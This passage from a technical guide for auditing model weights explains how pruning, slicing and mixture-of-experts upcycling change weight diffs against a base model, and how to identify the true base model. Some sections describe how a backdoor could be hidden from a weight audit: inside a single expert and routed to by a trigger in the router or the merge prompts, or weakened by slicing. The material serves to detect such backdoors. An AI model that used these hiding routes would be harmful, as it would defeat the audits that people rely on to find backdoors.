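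When this score was used to choose which quarter of its layers to remove, Llama 2 7B kept 91.4% of its average result on ten tests, compared with 88.5% with ShortGPT. The whole lead comes from one test, WSC, on which the model pruned with this score got 60.6 and the full model got 37.5. On the other nine tests, ShortGPT did slightly better, averaging 44.0 against 43.0.

Both methods score layers one at a time. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, instead searched for the best set of layers to remove. They took four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, grouped the layers in pairs to limit the number of combinations, and tried every way of removing up to six pairs (up to four in the largest model). Together with a smaller search over single layers, this produced about 53,000 pruned models.

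They found that removing two nearby layers usually harms the model more than the two separate removals combined, so the best choice spreads the removals out. When four or more pairs were removed, the best choice always split the removed layers into two or three separate runs, and removing the best single block instead led to a perplexity 18 to 588% higher. The best choice also always kept a few critical layers, usually the earliest.

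If the developer fills the gap with a linear map, a repair that needs no further training, the best choice of what to remove becomes a single block, or a block and one more run. With six pairs removed from Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest possible perplexity was 84.2 without the repair and 35.1 with it, compared with 13.7 for the full model.

Which layers are removed also depends on what the developer measures. Su and colleagues chose layers to remove by how well the pruned model predicted Wikipedia text. Their search removed middle layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to 24–28%, about what guessing would give. ShortGPT removed late layers from the same models, which then scored 67–68%. An auditor therefore can't work out which layers were removed by assuming that the developer chose well.

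### The layer map after a deletion

Plain depth pruning copies the surviving matrices into a new file without changing them. To get the layer map, an auditor lists the base model's layer numbers, crosses out the removed ones and renumbers the rest. Suppose a developer removes layers 8, 9, 14, 15, 22 and 23 from a 32-layer model:

| Derivative's layers | Source in the base model | Shift |
|---|---|---|
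| 0–7 | 0–7 | 0 |
| 8–11 | 10–13 | 2 |
| 12–17 | 16–21 | 4 |
| 18–25 | 24–31 | 6 |

Subtracting layers with the same number pairs 8 layers correctly and 18 incorrectly. Even deleting layer 8 alone would misalign 23 of the remaining 31 layers. The mistake is easier to miss than in a deepened model, because every remaining layer has a base layer with the same number and shape.

As with copied layers, the diff between correctly matched weights is zero until someone trains the model further, but the model's behaviour can change drastically. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed a block of seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B and left the other 25 unchanged. The model's average accuracy on nine reasoning tests fell from 67.8% to 42.6%, and its average perplexity rose from 8.5 to about 2,400. The rebuilt reference here is the base model with the same layers deleted.

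The derivative permanently loses everything in the deleted layers, but the auditor can still read the original versions in the public base model. If the developer fine-tuned the model before pruning it, no trace remains of how fine-tuning changed those layers. Those changes can no longer affect the derivative directly, so losing them matters more for reconstructing the model's history than for judging whether it is safe now.

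### Repairs that replace layers with a linear map

After a deletion, the next remaining layer receives a stream that differs from the one it was trained on. A linear repair corrects the difference with a single matrix, which the developer fits on a small sample of text (the calibration data).

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, apply the matrix to the output of the last feed-forward block before the gap. In the notation used earlier, that layer normally computes h″ = h′ + W_down · m(h′). They run the full model on the calibration data, record the stream at the point where the removed layers ended, and look for a matrix T such that

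h′ + T · W_down · m(h′)

comes as close to that recorded stream as possible. If "close" means the smallest squared error, T has an exact formula. They also fit it by cosine similarity, which takes longer but usually works a little better. On Llama 2 7B with a quarter of the model removed, the cosine version kept 92.5% of the original performance without any training.

T and W_down are two matrices applied one after the other, so the developer can multiply them in advance and store only the product. The released file then looks like an ordinary, shorter model. But the diff for that down matrix is

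ΔW = T · W_down − W_down = (T − I) · W_down

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. This can be large. If T only made the block's output 10% stronger, the diff would already be 10% of the size of the weights, about ten times a typical light fine-tune, and a T that stands in for eight layers probably does more than that. On the calibration data, ΔW adds roughly what the deleted layers used to add. An auditor who decoded its strongest directions into words would mostly be reading the base model's own deleted layers.

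Estimating a single scaling factor works for copies at reduced strength but is not enough here. When Shopkhoev and colleagues restricted T to one scaling factor per channel, the perplexity of a pruned Llama 3 8B rose from 21 to 89.

Such a fold can be recognised from the weights. In Llama 3 8B, the down matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million entries, while T has only about 17 million. If some T reproduces all 59 million entries of the new matrix, apart from rounding, the change has the form of a linear repair. If someone also fine-tuned the matrix afterwards, the fit leaves only part of the fine-tuning change as a remainder, because it absorbs 4,096/14,336, or about 29%, of the energy of a change with no preferred direction. A perfect fit doesn't prove that the repair is harmless, since an attacker could add something to T. A sensible check would be to fit a fresh T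 on ordinary text and compare the two.

Other repairs keep the matrix separate. Yun and colleagues fit theirs to the whole stream at the gap instead of the output of one feed-forward block, and insert it as an extra step between the surviving layers. On the seven-layer deletion it raised average accuracy from 42.6% to 60.0%, slightly above the 59.7% of *ReplaceMe*. They also describe two alternatives, LinearPatch and Prune&Comp, which differ in where they make the correction:

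| Repair | Where the correction is | Correctly matched diff before further training |
|---|---|---|
| *ReplaceMe*, standard form | Multiplied into the last down matrix before the gap | Probably large in that matrix, zero elsewhere |
| *ReplaceMe*, separate form | Its own matrix | Zero in all surviving matrices |
| Prune&Comp | Rescaled weights next to the gap | Rescaled copies of the original weights |
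| LinearPatch | Its own matrix | Zero in all surviving matrices |
| *Ghosted Layers* | Its own matrix | Zero in all surviving matrices |

A separate repair matrix has no counterpart in the base model, so the natural comparison is with the identity matrix, which would leave the residual stream unchanged. Yun and colleagues attach their repair matrix with a hook, which is code that runs after a layer, so an auditor who loads only the standard layers could miss it.

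None of these repairs restores the deleted layers. A single linear map can't reproduce their attention heads or nonlinear steps, and many different sets of layers would lead to nearly the same T. To rebuild the reference, an auditor needs the base model, the list of deleted layers and ideally the same calibration data. The exact formula always gives the same T for the same inputs.

### Selecting rows and columns

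Width pruning keeps some rows and columns of a matrix and drops the others. We can write this as

W′ = S_out W S_inᵀ

Each S is a selection matrix, made of some of the rows of an identity matrix. S_out picks the rows of W that survive and S_in picks the columns. Take a matrix with three rows and three columns (semicolons separate the rows):

W = [1 2 3; 4 5 6; 7 8 9]

To keep rows 1 and 3 and columns 2 and 3, we use

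S_out = [1 0 0; 0 0 1] and S_in = [0 1 0; 0 0 1]

and get W′ = [2 3; 8 9]. The direct subtraction W′ − W is undefined, because one matrix has four entries and the other has nine. A script might get round this by cropping W to its top left corner, [1 2; 4 5]. It would then report a diff of [1 1; 4 4] for a model that nobody has trained. With the right selection, the diff is

ΔW = W′ − S_out W S_inᵀ

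which is zero here, as it should be.

The same formula shows what happens to fine-tuning that came before the pruning. If the developer pruned W + Δ instead of W, then

S_out (W + Δ) S_inᵀ − S_out W S_inᵀ = S_out Δ S_inᵀ

so the auditor sees the part of the earlier change in the surviving rows and columns, and the rest is gone. A direction that was clear in the full diff may be weaker or incomplete in this one.

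The selections in different matrices have to agree, because each part of a transformer has entries in several of them:

| Removed part | Matrices that lose rows | Matrices that lose columns |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | Gate and up in one layer | Down in the same layer |
| Attention head | Q, K and V in one layer | O in the same layer |
| Channel | O and down in every layer | Q, K, V, gate and up in every layer, the embedding table and the output matrix |

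Removing a channel also deletes its scale in every normalisation step. Removing attention heads deletes rows in whole blocks, each 128 rows long in Llama 2 7B.

### Removing hidden units and heads

*LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) finds these linked parts automatically. It starts from one unit and adds any unit that receives input only from it or sends output only to it. It repeats the search from each added unit until the group stops growing, then keeps or removes the whole group together.

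Ma and colleagues choose which groups of weights to remove by estimating how much the model's prediction error would change without each group. The simplest estimate for a weight w is the size of w · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and ∂L/∂w is how fast L changes as w changes. They compute this on ten short text samples, add up the results for each group and remove the groups with the lowest totals. They then train the pruned model for a few more hours to restore its quality.

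Linked rows and columns have to be removed together. When Ma and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA 7B but chose the rows and columns separately for each matrix, perplexity reached 68,378, compared with 19.1 when they removed linked groups. Even after recovery training, the separately pruned model's perplexity was above 13,000. Any working pruned model must therefore have kept the same hidden units in a layer's gate, up and down matrices, so an auditor who finds the selection in one matrix can test it on the other two.

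Hidden units and heads are also the easiest width changes to undo. A surviving hidden unit keeps all its weights, so with the right selection the auditor can compare the whole unit. Recovery training in *LLM-Pruner* uses LoRA, which adds a product PQ of two thin matrices to each pruned matrix. If the developer did no other training, then

W′ − S_out W S_inᵀ = PQ

and the diff has only a few directions. What is lost is the contents of the removed units and heads, including the patterns they responded to and what they wrote into the stream. Developers still use this kind of pruning. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a recent model for Polish, made smaller by pruning and then trained to imitate its larger original.

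### Merging key and value heads

Some developers merge heads instead of deleting them. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which saves memory when the model generates long texts. A simple way to convert an existing model is to average the key matrices of each group, do the same for the value matrices, and train the model further. For a group of four key heads,

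K′ = ¼ (K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄)

The selection formula still works if S_out can average as well as select. Each of its rows then has four entries of ¼ instead of a single 1. The query and output matrices keep all their heads.

As with averaged layers, subtracting only one of the original heads leaves a large difference even before any further training. If the four heads are unrelated and equally large, K′ − K₁ is about 87% of the size of K₁. An auditor who knows which heads were grouped can average the base model's heads in the same way, which gives a diff of zero if the model hasn't been trained further.

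Averaging four key heads into one head, K′, removes the differences between them. Many sets of four matrices have the same average, so nobody can recover the individual heads from K′. If earlier fine-tuning changed only one of the four heads, that change is a quarter as large in K′, and changes to different heads in opposite directions can cancel completely.

### Removing channels: Sheared LLaMA

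Removing channels hurts the model more than removing heads or hidden units. At 20% pruning, before recovery training, *LLM-Pruner* reports a perplexity of 74.6 when channels are removed and about 19 when heads and hidden units are removed. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the first and last layers, which are especially sensitive to pruning. A developer can leave the heads and hidden units in those layers intact, but removing a channel affects every layer.

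Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, remove layers, channels, heads and hidden units together. They started from Llama 2 7B and chose the final shape in advance, following two existing small models:

| | Llama 2 7B | Sheared LLaMA 2.7B | Sheared LLaMA 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Channels | 4,096 | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Hidden units per layer | 11,008 | 6,912 | 5,504 |
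| Heads per layer | 32 | 20 | 16 |

The method multiplies each part's output by a number called a mask. A mask of 1 keeps the part, and a mask of 0 removes it. Training adjusts the masks, with a penalty that pushes their totals towards the chosen shape. At the end, the method keeps the highest-scoring parts.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model keeps half the hidden units and half the channels, so each surviving gate matrix has only a quarter of its original entries. Each surviving hidden unit has lost its input and output weights for the 2,048 removed channels. An auditor can compare the unit's remaining weights with the base model's but can't tell how earlier fine-tuning had changed the missing ones.

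A second difficulty is that Xia and colleagues trained the weights and the masks together, on 0.4 billion tokens. The pruned model was therefore never an exact selection of weights from Llama 2 7B, and even a perfectly rebuilt reference would differ from it at the moment of pruning. In rare cases a mask also ended up between 0 and 1, and they multiplied it into the weights, which rescaled that part of the model.

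Xia and colleagues then trained the pruned models on another 50 billion tokens. The same amount of training on Korean text moved the deepened model in *CHERRY* very far from its original weights. The pruned models may have moved less because they were trained on mostly familiar kinds of text, but a comparison with the original model would still mix a large change from this recovery training with anything a later developer adds. The best reference for a later fine-tune is the released Sheared LLaMA model. It has the same shape, and subtracting it removes the effects of both the pruning and the recovery training.

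All of this requires knowing which parts were kept. If the developer doesn't publish that information, as with the small Llama 3.2 models that Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, the auditor has to recover it from the weights.

### SliceGPT: rotating before cutting

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) also shrinks the residual stream, but first rotates it so that each new channel is a mixture of the old ones. It then drops the new channels that matter least.

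A rotation is a matrix R with RᵀR = I, so it turns vectors without changing their length. The usual normalisation step in recent models divides the stream by its length, which a rotation doesn't affect. So if every writer produces a rotated output and every reader undoes the rotation, the model computes exactly what it did before. The normalisation step's scales would break this equivalence because they act on individual channels. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore first multiply the scales into the readers that follow.

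They choose R by principal component analysis. This runs calibration text through the model and finds the directions in which the stream is largest, in order. Cutting the last directions then does the least damage to the stream on that text. With A for the normalisation scales and S for the selection, the writers and readers become

W′_O = S Rᵀ W_O and W′_gate = W_gate A R Sᵀ

and the other writers and readers change in the same way. Because of the R in the middle, no choice of S alone can restore the match. Suppose a writer has two rows, [1 3] and [5 1], and the rotation makes the first new channel an equal mixture of the two. Its row is their sum divided by √2, or about [4.2 2.8]. Neither original row matches it, so there is nothing for a selection matrix to select. In a model with 4,096 channels, a new channel that drew equally on all of them would have a cosine similarity of only 1/64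 with each.

The comparison is also harder because one rotation doesn't suit the whole model. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the important directions differ from block to block, so they compute a new R for each. An extra matrix between blocks then turns the stream from one set of directions to the next. These matrices have no counterpart in the base model, but they are a clear sign that a model has been sliced.

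An auditor can rebuild the reference by repeating the procedure on the base model with the same calibration text and settings. Even numerical precision matters, since computing the directions at lower precision changed the final accuracy. The method rotates only the stream, so hidden units and heads keep their order, and an auditor can still match them by position when the calibration text is unknown.

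Slicing permanently removes the parts of the weights that read from or wrote to the discarded directions. This seems to do little harm in ordinary use. With 25% slicing, Llama 2 70B kept 96% of its performance on standard tests, and 99% after brief recovery training. But slicing discards the directions that ordinary text uses least, and a backdoor trigger may use one of them. Slicing a backdoored model could therefore delete part of the backdoor, leaving a weaker trace in the diff and perhaps a backdoor that still works.

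## What happens when a dense model is turned into a mixture of experts?

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture of experts replaces some or all of the feed-forward blocks with several parallel ones, and each token passes through only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. They often build the mixture from a trained dense model, which they call upcycling, instead of training it from scratch.

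Upcycling changes the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of a large model's weights, and usually leaves the layers, attention heads and channels as they were. One block in the base model may become dozens of experts, some containing only part of the original block. Upcycling also adds a router, which the base model doesn't have.

### Experts and routers

Each of the parallel blocks is an expert, with its own gate, up and down matrices. The new component is the router, a small matrix R in each converted layer that determines which experts process a token. It has one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives each expert a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

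p = softmax(R · x)

The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Some models choose the experts before applying the softmax. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) explains that Mixtral applies the softmax only to the scores of the top k experts, so their weights always add up to 1.

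The order of the softmax and the top-k selection affects the model's output right after conversion. Suppose a layer has eight experts, all exact copies of the base model's block, and the router gives each a weight of about 1/8. With k = 2, applying the softmax first makes the layer's output about a quarter of the original block's. Mixtral's order, which selects the top k first, gives exactly the original output. An auditor who rebuilds the reference therefore needs the right routing code as well as the right weights, or the reference will behave differently from the model the developer started with.

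### Sparse upcycling

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the basic recipe, which they tested on language and image models:

1. Copy the embeddings, attention blocks, normalisation steps and output layer from the dense model.
2. Choose which feed-forward blocks to convert (half of them by default) and copy the rest unchanged.
3. Replace each chosen block with a set of experts, typically 32, each an identical copy of that block.
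4. Add a router with random weights to each converted layer.
5. Continue training the whole model.

The model's quality drops at first and then recovers. In one set of language experiments, a mixture of experts trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's original training compute to catch up with one upcycled from the dense model.

For the copied parts, the weight diff works as it does for any fine-tuned model. In the converted layers, every expert has the same counterpart, so an auditor subtracts the same base block from each:

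Δᵢ = Wᵢ − W_base

A script that pairs matrices by name will probably miss this, because the base model has no matrix called "expert 5". If the script skips whatever it can't pair, it may leave out most of the model. In *DeRS*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that the experts hold 3.4 of the 5 billion parameters in MoE-LLaVA-Phi, an upcycled model that answers questions about images.

Huang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity above 0.999 between that model's trained experts and the original block, in the first and last converted layers. For two matrices of equal norm with cosine similarity c, the relative size of the difference is √(2 − 2c), so 0.999 corresponds to a diff of at most 4.5%, which is well within the normal range for fine-tuning.

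Longer training can move the experts much further from the original weights if the learning rate is high. He et al. upcycled a two-billion-parameter model and trained it on about 110 billion tokens. The experts stayed close to the original when training continued at the low learning rate used at the end of pretraining. Raising the learning rate back to its earlier peak produced a better model, but the average similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. By the same formula, that is a diff of roughly 77 to 89% of the size of the weights, even though each expert is compared with the weights it was copied from.

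### Splitting a block into smaller experts

Many newer mixtures use more and smaller experts. A small expert can't hold a whole feed-forward block, so the developer has to divide the block's hidden units among several.

He et al. cut the block into G equal segments and make E copies of each. With G = 8 and E = 8, there are 64 experts, each with an eighth of the hidden units. As in width pruning, each expert is compared with selected rows and columns of the base block, but no hidden unit is lost because the eight segments together contain them all.

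The router must choose exactly one copy of each segment to reproduce the original block. A random router almost never does this, and He and colleagues found that models initialised with one never recovered their original quality. Their solution, virtual group initialisation, gives the router only E different rows, one for each copy of a segment, and repeats those rows for every segment. The same row then scores highest in every segment, so if there are eight segments, a token that uses eight experts gets one complete block.

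The output is still too weak. With the softmax first and 64 experts, each weight is about 1/64, and so is the sum of the eight segments relative to the original output. He and colleagues compensate by multiplying the expert weights by

c = ∛(E · G² / T)

where T is the number of experts per token. Here c = ∛(8 · 64 / 8) = 4. The cube root is there because the scaling takes effect three times. Their 15-billion-parameter model squares the output of its first feed-forward matrix, which contributes 4², and the second matrix contributes another 4, for a total of 64. They found that the same rule worked for gated blocks too.

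An auditor who selects the right hidden units but misses the scaling gets

4W − W = 3W

which is a diff of 300% before any training. As with copied layers at reduced strength, the auditor has to estimate the factor first and subtract 4W. Dividing the result by 4 then makes its size comparable with an ordinary diff. Whole-block experts can be scaled as well. For eight of them with one active per token, the formula gives c = 2, and an uncorrected diff is as large as the original weights.

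These methods are now easy to use. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists virtual groups and weight scaling as features of Megatron Core, a widely used training library.

Some developers choose the hidden units at random instead of cutting the block into segments. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes a multimodal model with 128 experts, each starting from its own random sample of 1,024 of the base block's 14,336 hidden units. Each base unit therefore appears in about nine experts on average, and about one unit per block is left out. The developers used each expert's number to set its random seed, so anyone with their code could regenerate the selections exactly. An auditor who doesn't have the code has to match the hidden units by their weights.

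### Re-initialising part of each expert

When experts start out identical, little in training makes them become different. *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) found that plain upcycling gives a model a good start but slows its later progress. Its method copies the block into every expert, then overwrites part of each copy with random numbers.

For each expert, the method randomly picks a fraction r of the hidden units and replaces their weights in all three matrices with random values that have the same mean and spread as the originals. The other units keep their weights. Setting r to one half worked best. A mixture built this way, with 5.9 billion active parameters, averaged 44.4 across twelve tests, against 44.5 for a dense 13-billion-parameter model that took almost four times as much compute to train.

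The evidence that this helps is mixed. When He and colleagues shuffled the hidden units and re-initialised half of the weights, they saw no improvement on their two-billion-parameter model. Their run was shorter than the 500 billion tokens that Nakamura and colleagues used for most comparisons, which may explain the difference. Developers still use the method. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a family of open multilingual models built by combining it with splitting and weight scaling.

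Re-initialisation does more damage to the diff than splitting does, because the new random weights have no counterpart at all. With r = ½, half of each matrix matches the base model perfectly and the other half is unrelated to it. Before any further training, the squared size of the diff is

½ · 0 + ½ · 2‖W‖² = ‖W‖²

so the diff is as large as the weights themselves. The cosine similarity for the whole matrix is about 0.5, which is also misleading, because no hidden unit is half similar. Each one has a similarity of either 1 or about 0.

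Nakamura and colleagues overwrite whole hidden units, so a unit that no longer resembles its counterpart in the gate matrix should not resemble it in the up and down matrices either. The auditor can use this to identify the overwritten units, leave them out and compute the diff on the rest. After long training, the overwritten units may be harder to tell from the others.

Nearly all of the base block's units survive in at least one expert. With eight experts and r = ½, a given unit has a 1 in 256 chance of being overwritten in all eight, and the same chance of surviving in all eight.

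### Two upcycled Qwen models

Alibaba's Qwen team has released two well-known upcycled models, and its descriptions of them show how much an auditor may have to guess.

Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, released in early 2024, has 14.3 billion parameters and uses 2.7 billion of them for each token. In its announcement, Qwen says it made small experts by partitioning a feed-forward block into segments. In each layer, the router picks four of 60 experts for each token, and four shared experts process every token. Qwen also says that "introducing randomness during initialization" sped up training, but doesn't specify what kind of randomness or how much.

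The name of the base model is unclear. In its announcement and model card, Qwen calls it Qwen-1.8B, which is also the name of a model from the previous generation. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, instead named Qwen1.5-1.8B and found that the mixture-of-experts model's embeddings and attention weights match that model's, with the channels in the same order.

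Qwen2-57B-A14B is better documented. According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), it comes from Qwen2-7B, and both models have 28 layers, 3,584 channels and the same number of heads. Qwen2-7B has 18,944 hidden units per layer, and each expert has 2,560. The developers made several copies of each feed-forward block, shuffled the hidden units within each copy, cut the experts out of the copies and discarded what was left. They then re-initialised half of each expert's parameters at random and trained the model on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

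The report doesn't specify the shuffled order or whether the developers re-initialised whole hidden units or scattered entries. Nakamura and colleagues found the description too brief to tell whether the method was the same as theirs. If it was, each expert started with 1,280 intact hidden units, or about 7% of the base block, in an unknown order.

The different parts of an upcycled model therefore need different references:

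| Part of the mixture | Counterpart in the dense model | What to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, attention, normalisation, output matrix | One of its own | The base matrix |
| Feed-forward blocks left dense | One of its own | The base block |
| Whole-block experts | One block, shared by all experts in the layer | The base block, times any scaling factor |
| Smaller experts | A slice of one block, often shared with other experts | The matching rows and columns, times any scaling factor |
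| Re-initialised hidden units | None | Nothing |
| Router | None | Nothing |

As with Sheared LLaMA, the best reference for a later fine-tune of Qwen2-57B-A14B is the released model itself. It has the same experts in the same order, and it includes a router.

### Experts from different fine-tuned models

Experts need not all come from the same model. In a method called Branch-Train-MiX, developers train several copies of a dense model on different subjects and then combine them. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with four models, namely the original and three versions trained further on Japanese, English and code. Each model's feed-forward blocks became two of the eight experts. All other weights were averages over the four models, so their diff at that point was

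Δ_attention = ¼ (0 + Δ_Japanese + Δ_English + Δ_code)

Anything that only the Japanese version's attention blocks had learned remains at a quarter of its strength, while that model's changes in the experts keep their full strength. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that also averages everything outside the feed-forward blocks but needs no training after the models are combined.

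Hobbyists can do something similar with mergekit-moe, a script that comes with mergekit, the tool used for frankenmerges. According to its documentation, the script takes the attention and normalisation weights from one model and the feed-forward blocks from others, one model per expert, without averaging any weights. The documentation calls the model that supplies the attention weights the "base" model, but it can itself be a fine-tune. In one example, the base is Hermes-2-Pro-Mistral-7B, and the four experts come from Hermes itself, a biomedical model, a storytelling model and a German one. All four models are versions of Mistral 7B.

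As with Goliath, subtracting the common ancestor, here Mistral 7B, leaves the fine-tuning changes of several models. But here every layer mixes the parents, with Hermes's changes in the attention blocks and a different model's in each expert. The biomedical model contributed its feed-forward blocks and none of its attention changes, so if it had a backdoor that depended on both, the mixture would contain only the feed-forward part. An auditor would find traces of it in one expert and would have to run the model to learn whether the backdoor still works.

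### The average change and each expert's deviation

With many experts per layer, it helps to separate what they all learned from what only some of them did. For n experts with the same counterpart, let W̄ be the average of their weights. Each expert's diff is then the sum of two parts:

Δᵢ = Δ̄ + δᵢ

Δ̄ = W̄ − W_base and δᵢ = Wᵢ − W̄

Δ̄ is the average change, and δᵢ is expert i's deviation from it. The deviations add up to zero. They don't depend on the base model, so an auditor can compute them even when the base model is unknown.

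Suppose a layer has four experts. Ordinary training has moved all of them along one direction with strength 5, and someone has planted a change of strength 4 along a different, perpendicular direction in expert 3 only:

| | Ordinary change | Planted change |
|---|---|---|
| Diff of experts 1, 2 and 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Diff of expert 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average change | 5 | 1 |
| Deviation of expert 3 | 0 | 3 |
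| Deviation of experts 1, 2 and 4 | 0 | −1 |

Averaging reduces the planted change from 4 to 1, so an auditor who looked only at the average could easily miss it. The change is visible in expert 3's own diff but is still weaker than the ordinary change. Expert 3's deviation contains only the planted change. However, the deviations of the other three experts contain a weak, reversed copy of it, even though those experts never had the change. An auditor can identify the expert with the planted change by checking each expert's full diff.

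In a real model, each expert also picks up unrelated changes of its own. If these are random, averaging n experts shrinks them by a factor of √n, but shrinks a change planted in a single expert by a factor of n. With four experts, the random changes fall to a half and the planted change to a quarter. Averaging makes a change that all the experts share easier to detect, because the shared change keeps its full strength while the random ones shrink. A shared change does not appear in the experts' deviations from the average, so the auditor needs both the average and the deviations.

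The average should include only experts that started from the same weights. With eight segments and eight copies of each, the auditor needs eight separate averages rather than one over all 64 experts. If some hidden units were re-initialised, the auditor has to average each unit over the experts that kept it. How often the router uses each expert also matters. In one of the plainly upcycled models that Nakamura and colleagues trained, the router sent nearly everything to two of the eight experts in each layer. An expert that never receives a token learns almost nothing, so averaging over all eight would shrink even a change that both working experts had learned to a quarter of its size.

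Researchers use similar splits to compress mixtures. *Delta Decompression for MoE-based LLMs Compression* (2025) stores a weighted average of the experts and a compressed deviation for each, giving more weight to experts that matter more to the output. Huang and colleagues train the model in this form from the start, with one shared block and a small correction per expert that begins at zero. The auditor can then read both parts directly from the file and compare the shared block with the base block and the corrections with zero.

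### Why a router matters without a reference

Routers are a tiny part of a model. In Qwen2-57B-A14B, each router has 64 rows of 3,584 numbers, and all 28 together make up about 0.01% of the weights. It would be easy to leave them out of an audit, especially since the base model has no corresponding weights to compare them with.

Changing only the router can change what a model does. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, froze all the experts in three models and trained only routers, amounting to 0.0095% of the parameters. They added a penalty that favored sending similar questions to similar experts. On MMLU, OLMoE's score rose from 57.8% to 69.0% and DeepSeekMoE's from 46.2% to 56.8%. Training DeepSeekMoE's routers without the penalty raised its score only to 49.3%. In all of these cases, a diff of the experts would be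 exactly zero. The same kind of training could also change a model in ways that aren't improvements.

To see how this works, suppose the router's weights for one token change from pᵢ to qᵢ. The layer's output then changes by

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · Eᵢ(x)

If all the experts are identical and the weights add up to 1 both times, this is zero. The router therefore has no influence immediately after plain upcycling with Mixtral's routing order, but gains influence as the experts become more different. In the example with four experts, the planted change in expert 3 affects only the tokens sent to that expert. An attacker could adjust the router's third row so that a trigger phrase sends tokens there. The expert's diff would then show the backdoor's effect, but what triggers it would be visible only in the router.

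In *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), each expert is a mask that switches off part of a frozen feed-forward block, so the experts have no weights of their own. In the main version, each of four experts uses half of the block's weights. The stored block is identical to the base model's, so its diff is zero, and everything the new layer has learned is in the masks and the router.

An auditor can still read a router directly, since each row is a direction in the residual stream that routes tokens to one expert. But the auditor has no way to separate a suspicious change from what the router learned in ordinary training. Using zero as the baseline leaves the two mixed together. Subtracting the router's random initial weights would remove only the random part, and developers rarely publish those weights.

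Some routers do have a usable reference. If the derivative is a fine-tune of a released mixture, its router can be compared with the released one. In its default mode, mergekit-moe computes each router row from the internal vectors that the donor model produces for a list of example prompts, such as "As a doctor of medicine," for the biomedical expert. With the configuration file, an auditor can repeat that calculation and compare the result with the router's weights. Checking the prompts is also useful, because anyone assembling a mixture could add a trigger phrase to an expert's list and steer the router without any training.

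With virtual groups, the router starts with several identical copies of each row. An auditor can therefore subtract one copy from another to see how they diverged in training, as with SOLAR's duplicated layers, without knowing the starting values.

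## Which base model should the derivative be compared with?

Every repair so far requires the auditor to know which base model a derivative came from. With the wrong base model, even a perfect layer map is useless, because the weights of unrelated models have almost nothing in common. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared models from seven families entry by entry and found an average cosine similarity of 0.034 between unrelated ones. For matrices of equal norm, that makes the diff about 139% of the size of the weights, nearly the same as for two mispaired layers. The diff's strongest directions come from the two models' separate pretraining and hide any changes from fine-tuning.

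The model card on Hugging Face, where most open models appear, is the obvious place to look for the base model. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that uploaders don't have to name a base model and that nobody checks what they enter. Even without bad intent, someone may leave the entry out or re-upload another person's model without its history.

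Restructured models are often worse documented. Qwen's name for the base of its first mixture of experts could refer to either of two models. Zhang and Goldstein note that it is unclear from the Qwen2.5 technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B is a continuation of Qwen2-7B. Frankenmerges and mixtures made with mergekit-moe have several parents, and only some of them may be listed on the model card. An auditor who doubts the card can compare each candidate with the derivative directly.

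### Tests that need only the weights

The simplest provenance test computes the cosine similarity between two models' weights, a score called PCS. In tests by Tang and colleagues, PCS was at least 0.998 for three lightly trained derivatives of Llama 2 7B, but 0.51 for Llemma, a mathematics model with hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. PCS also depends on the order of the weights. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the channels of Llama 3.1 8B without changing what the model computes, its PCS with the original fell to 0.04, about the level of an unrelated model.

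HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, gets round this by comparing products of matrices. An attention head scores two tokens x and y by computing (W_Q x) · (W_K y). This is a sum with one term for each coordinate of the head, so the order of the coordinates doesn't matter. Shuffling the channels rearranges x, y and the columns of both matrices in the same way, and this cancels too. HuRef takes a fixed list of tokens, puts their embeddings in the rows of a table E, and computes

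E · W_Qᵀ W_K · Eᵀ

which gives a score for every pair of tokens. It does something similar for the other attention matrices and the feed-forward block, then compares the results for the two models. The similarity between them, ICS, stayed at 1.0000 however Tang and colleagues shuffled the weights.

The list of tokens is the weak point, because a dishonest accuser can choose tokens that make two unrelated models look similar, as Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) show in *SELF*. Their method instead uses the singular values of W_QᵀW_K, which are the strengths σ in the decomposition used earlier for diffs. Shuffling the channels rearranges the entries of this product but doesn't affect its singular values. Fine-tuning changes them only slightly, because adding a change to a matrix can't move any singular value by more than the change's largest singular value. The method also uses the eigenvalues of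 a second product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, which are the factors by which a square matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn. Both lists also survive a cleverer disguise, in which someone multiplies W_Q by an invertible matrix and compensates in W_K.

Several 2026 methods use the singular values of single matrices, known as their spectrum:

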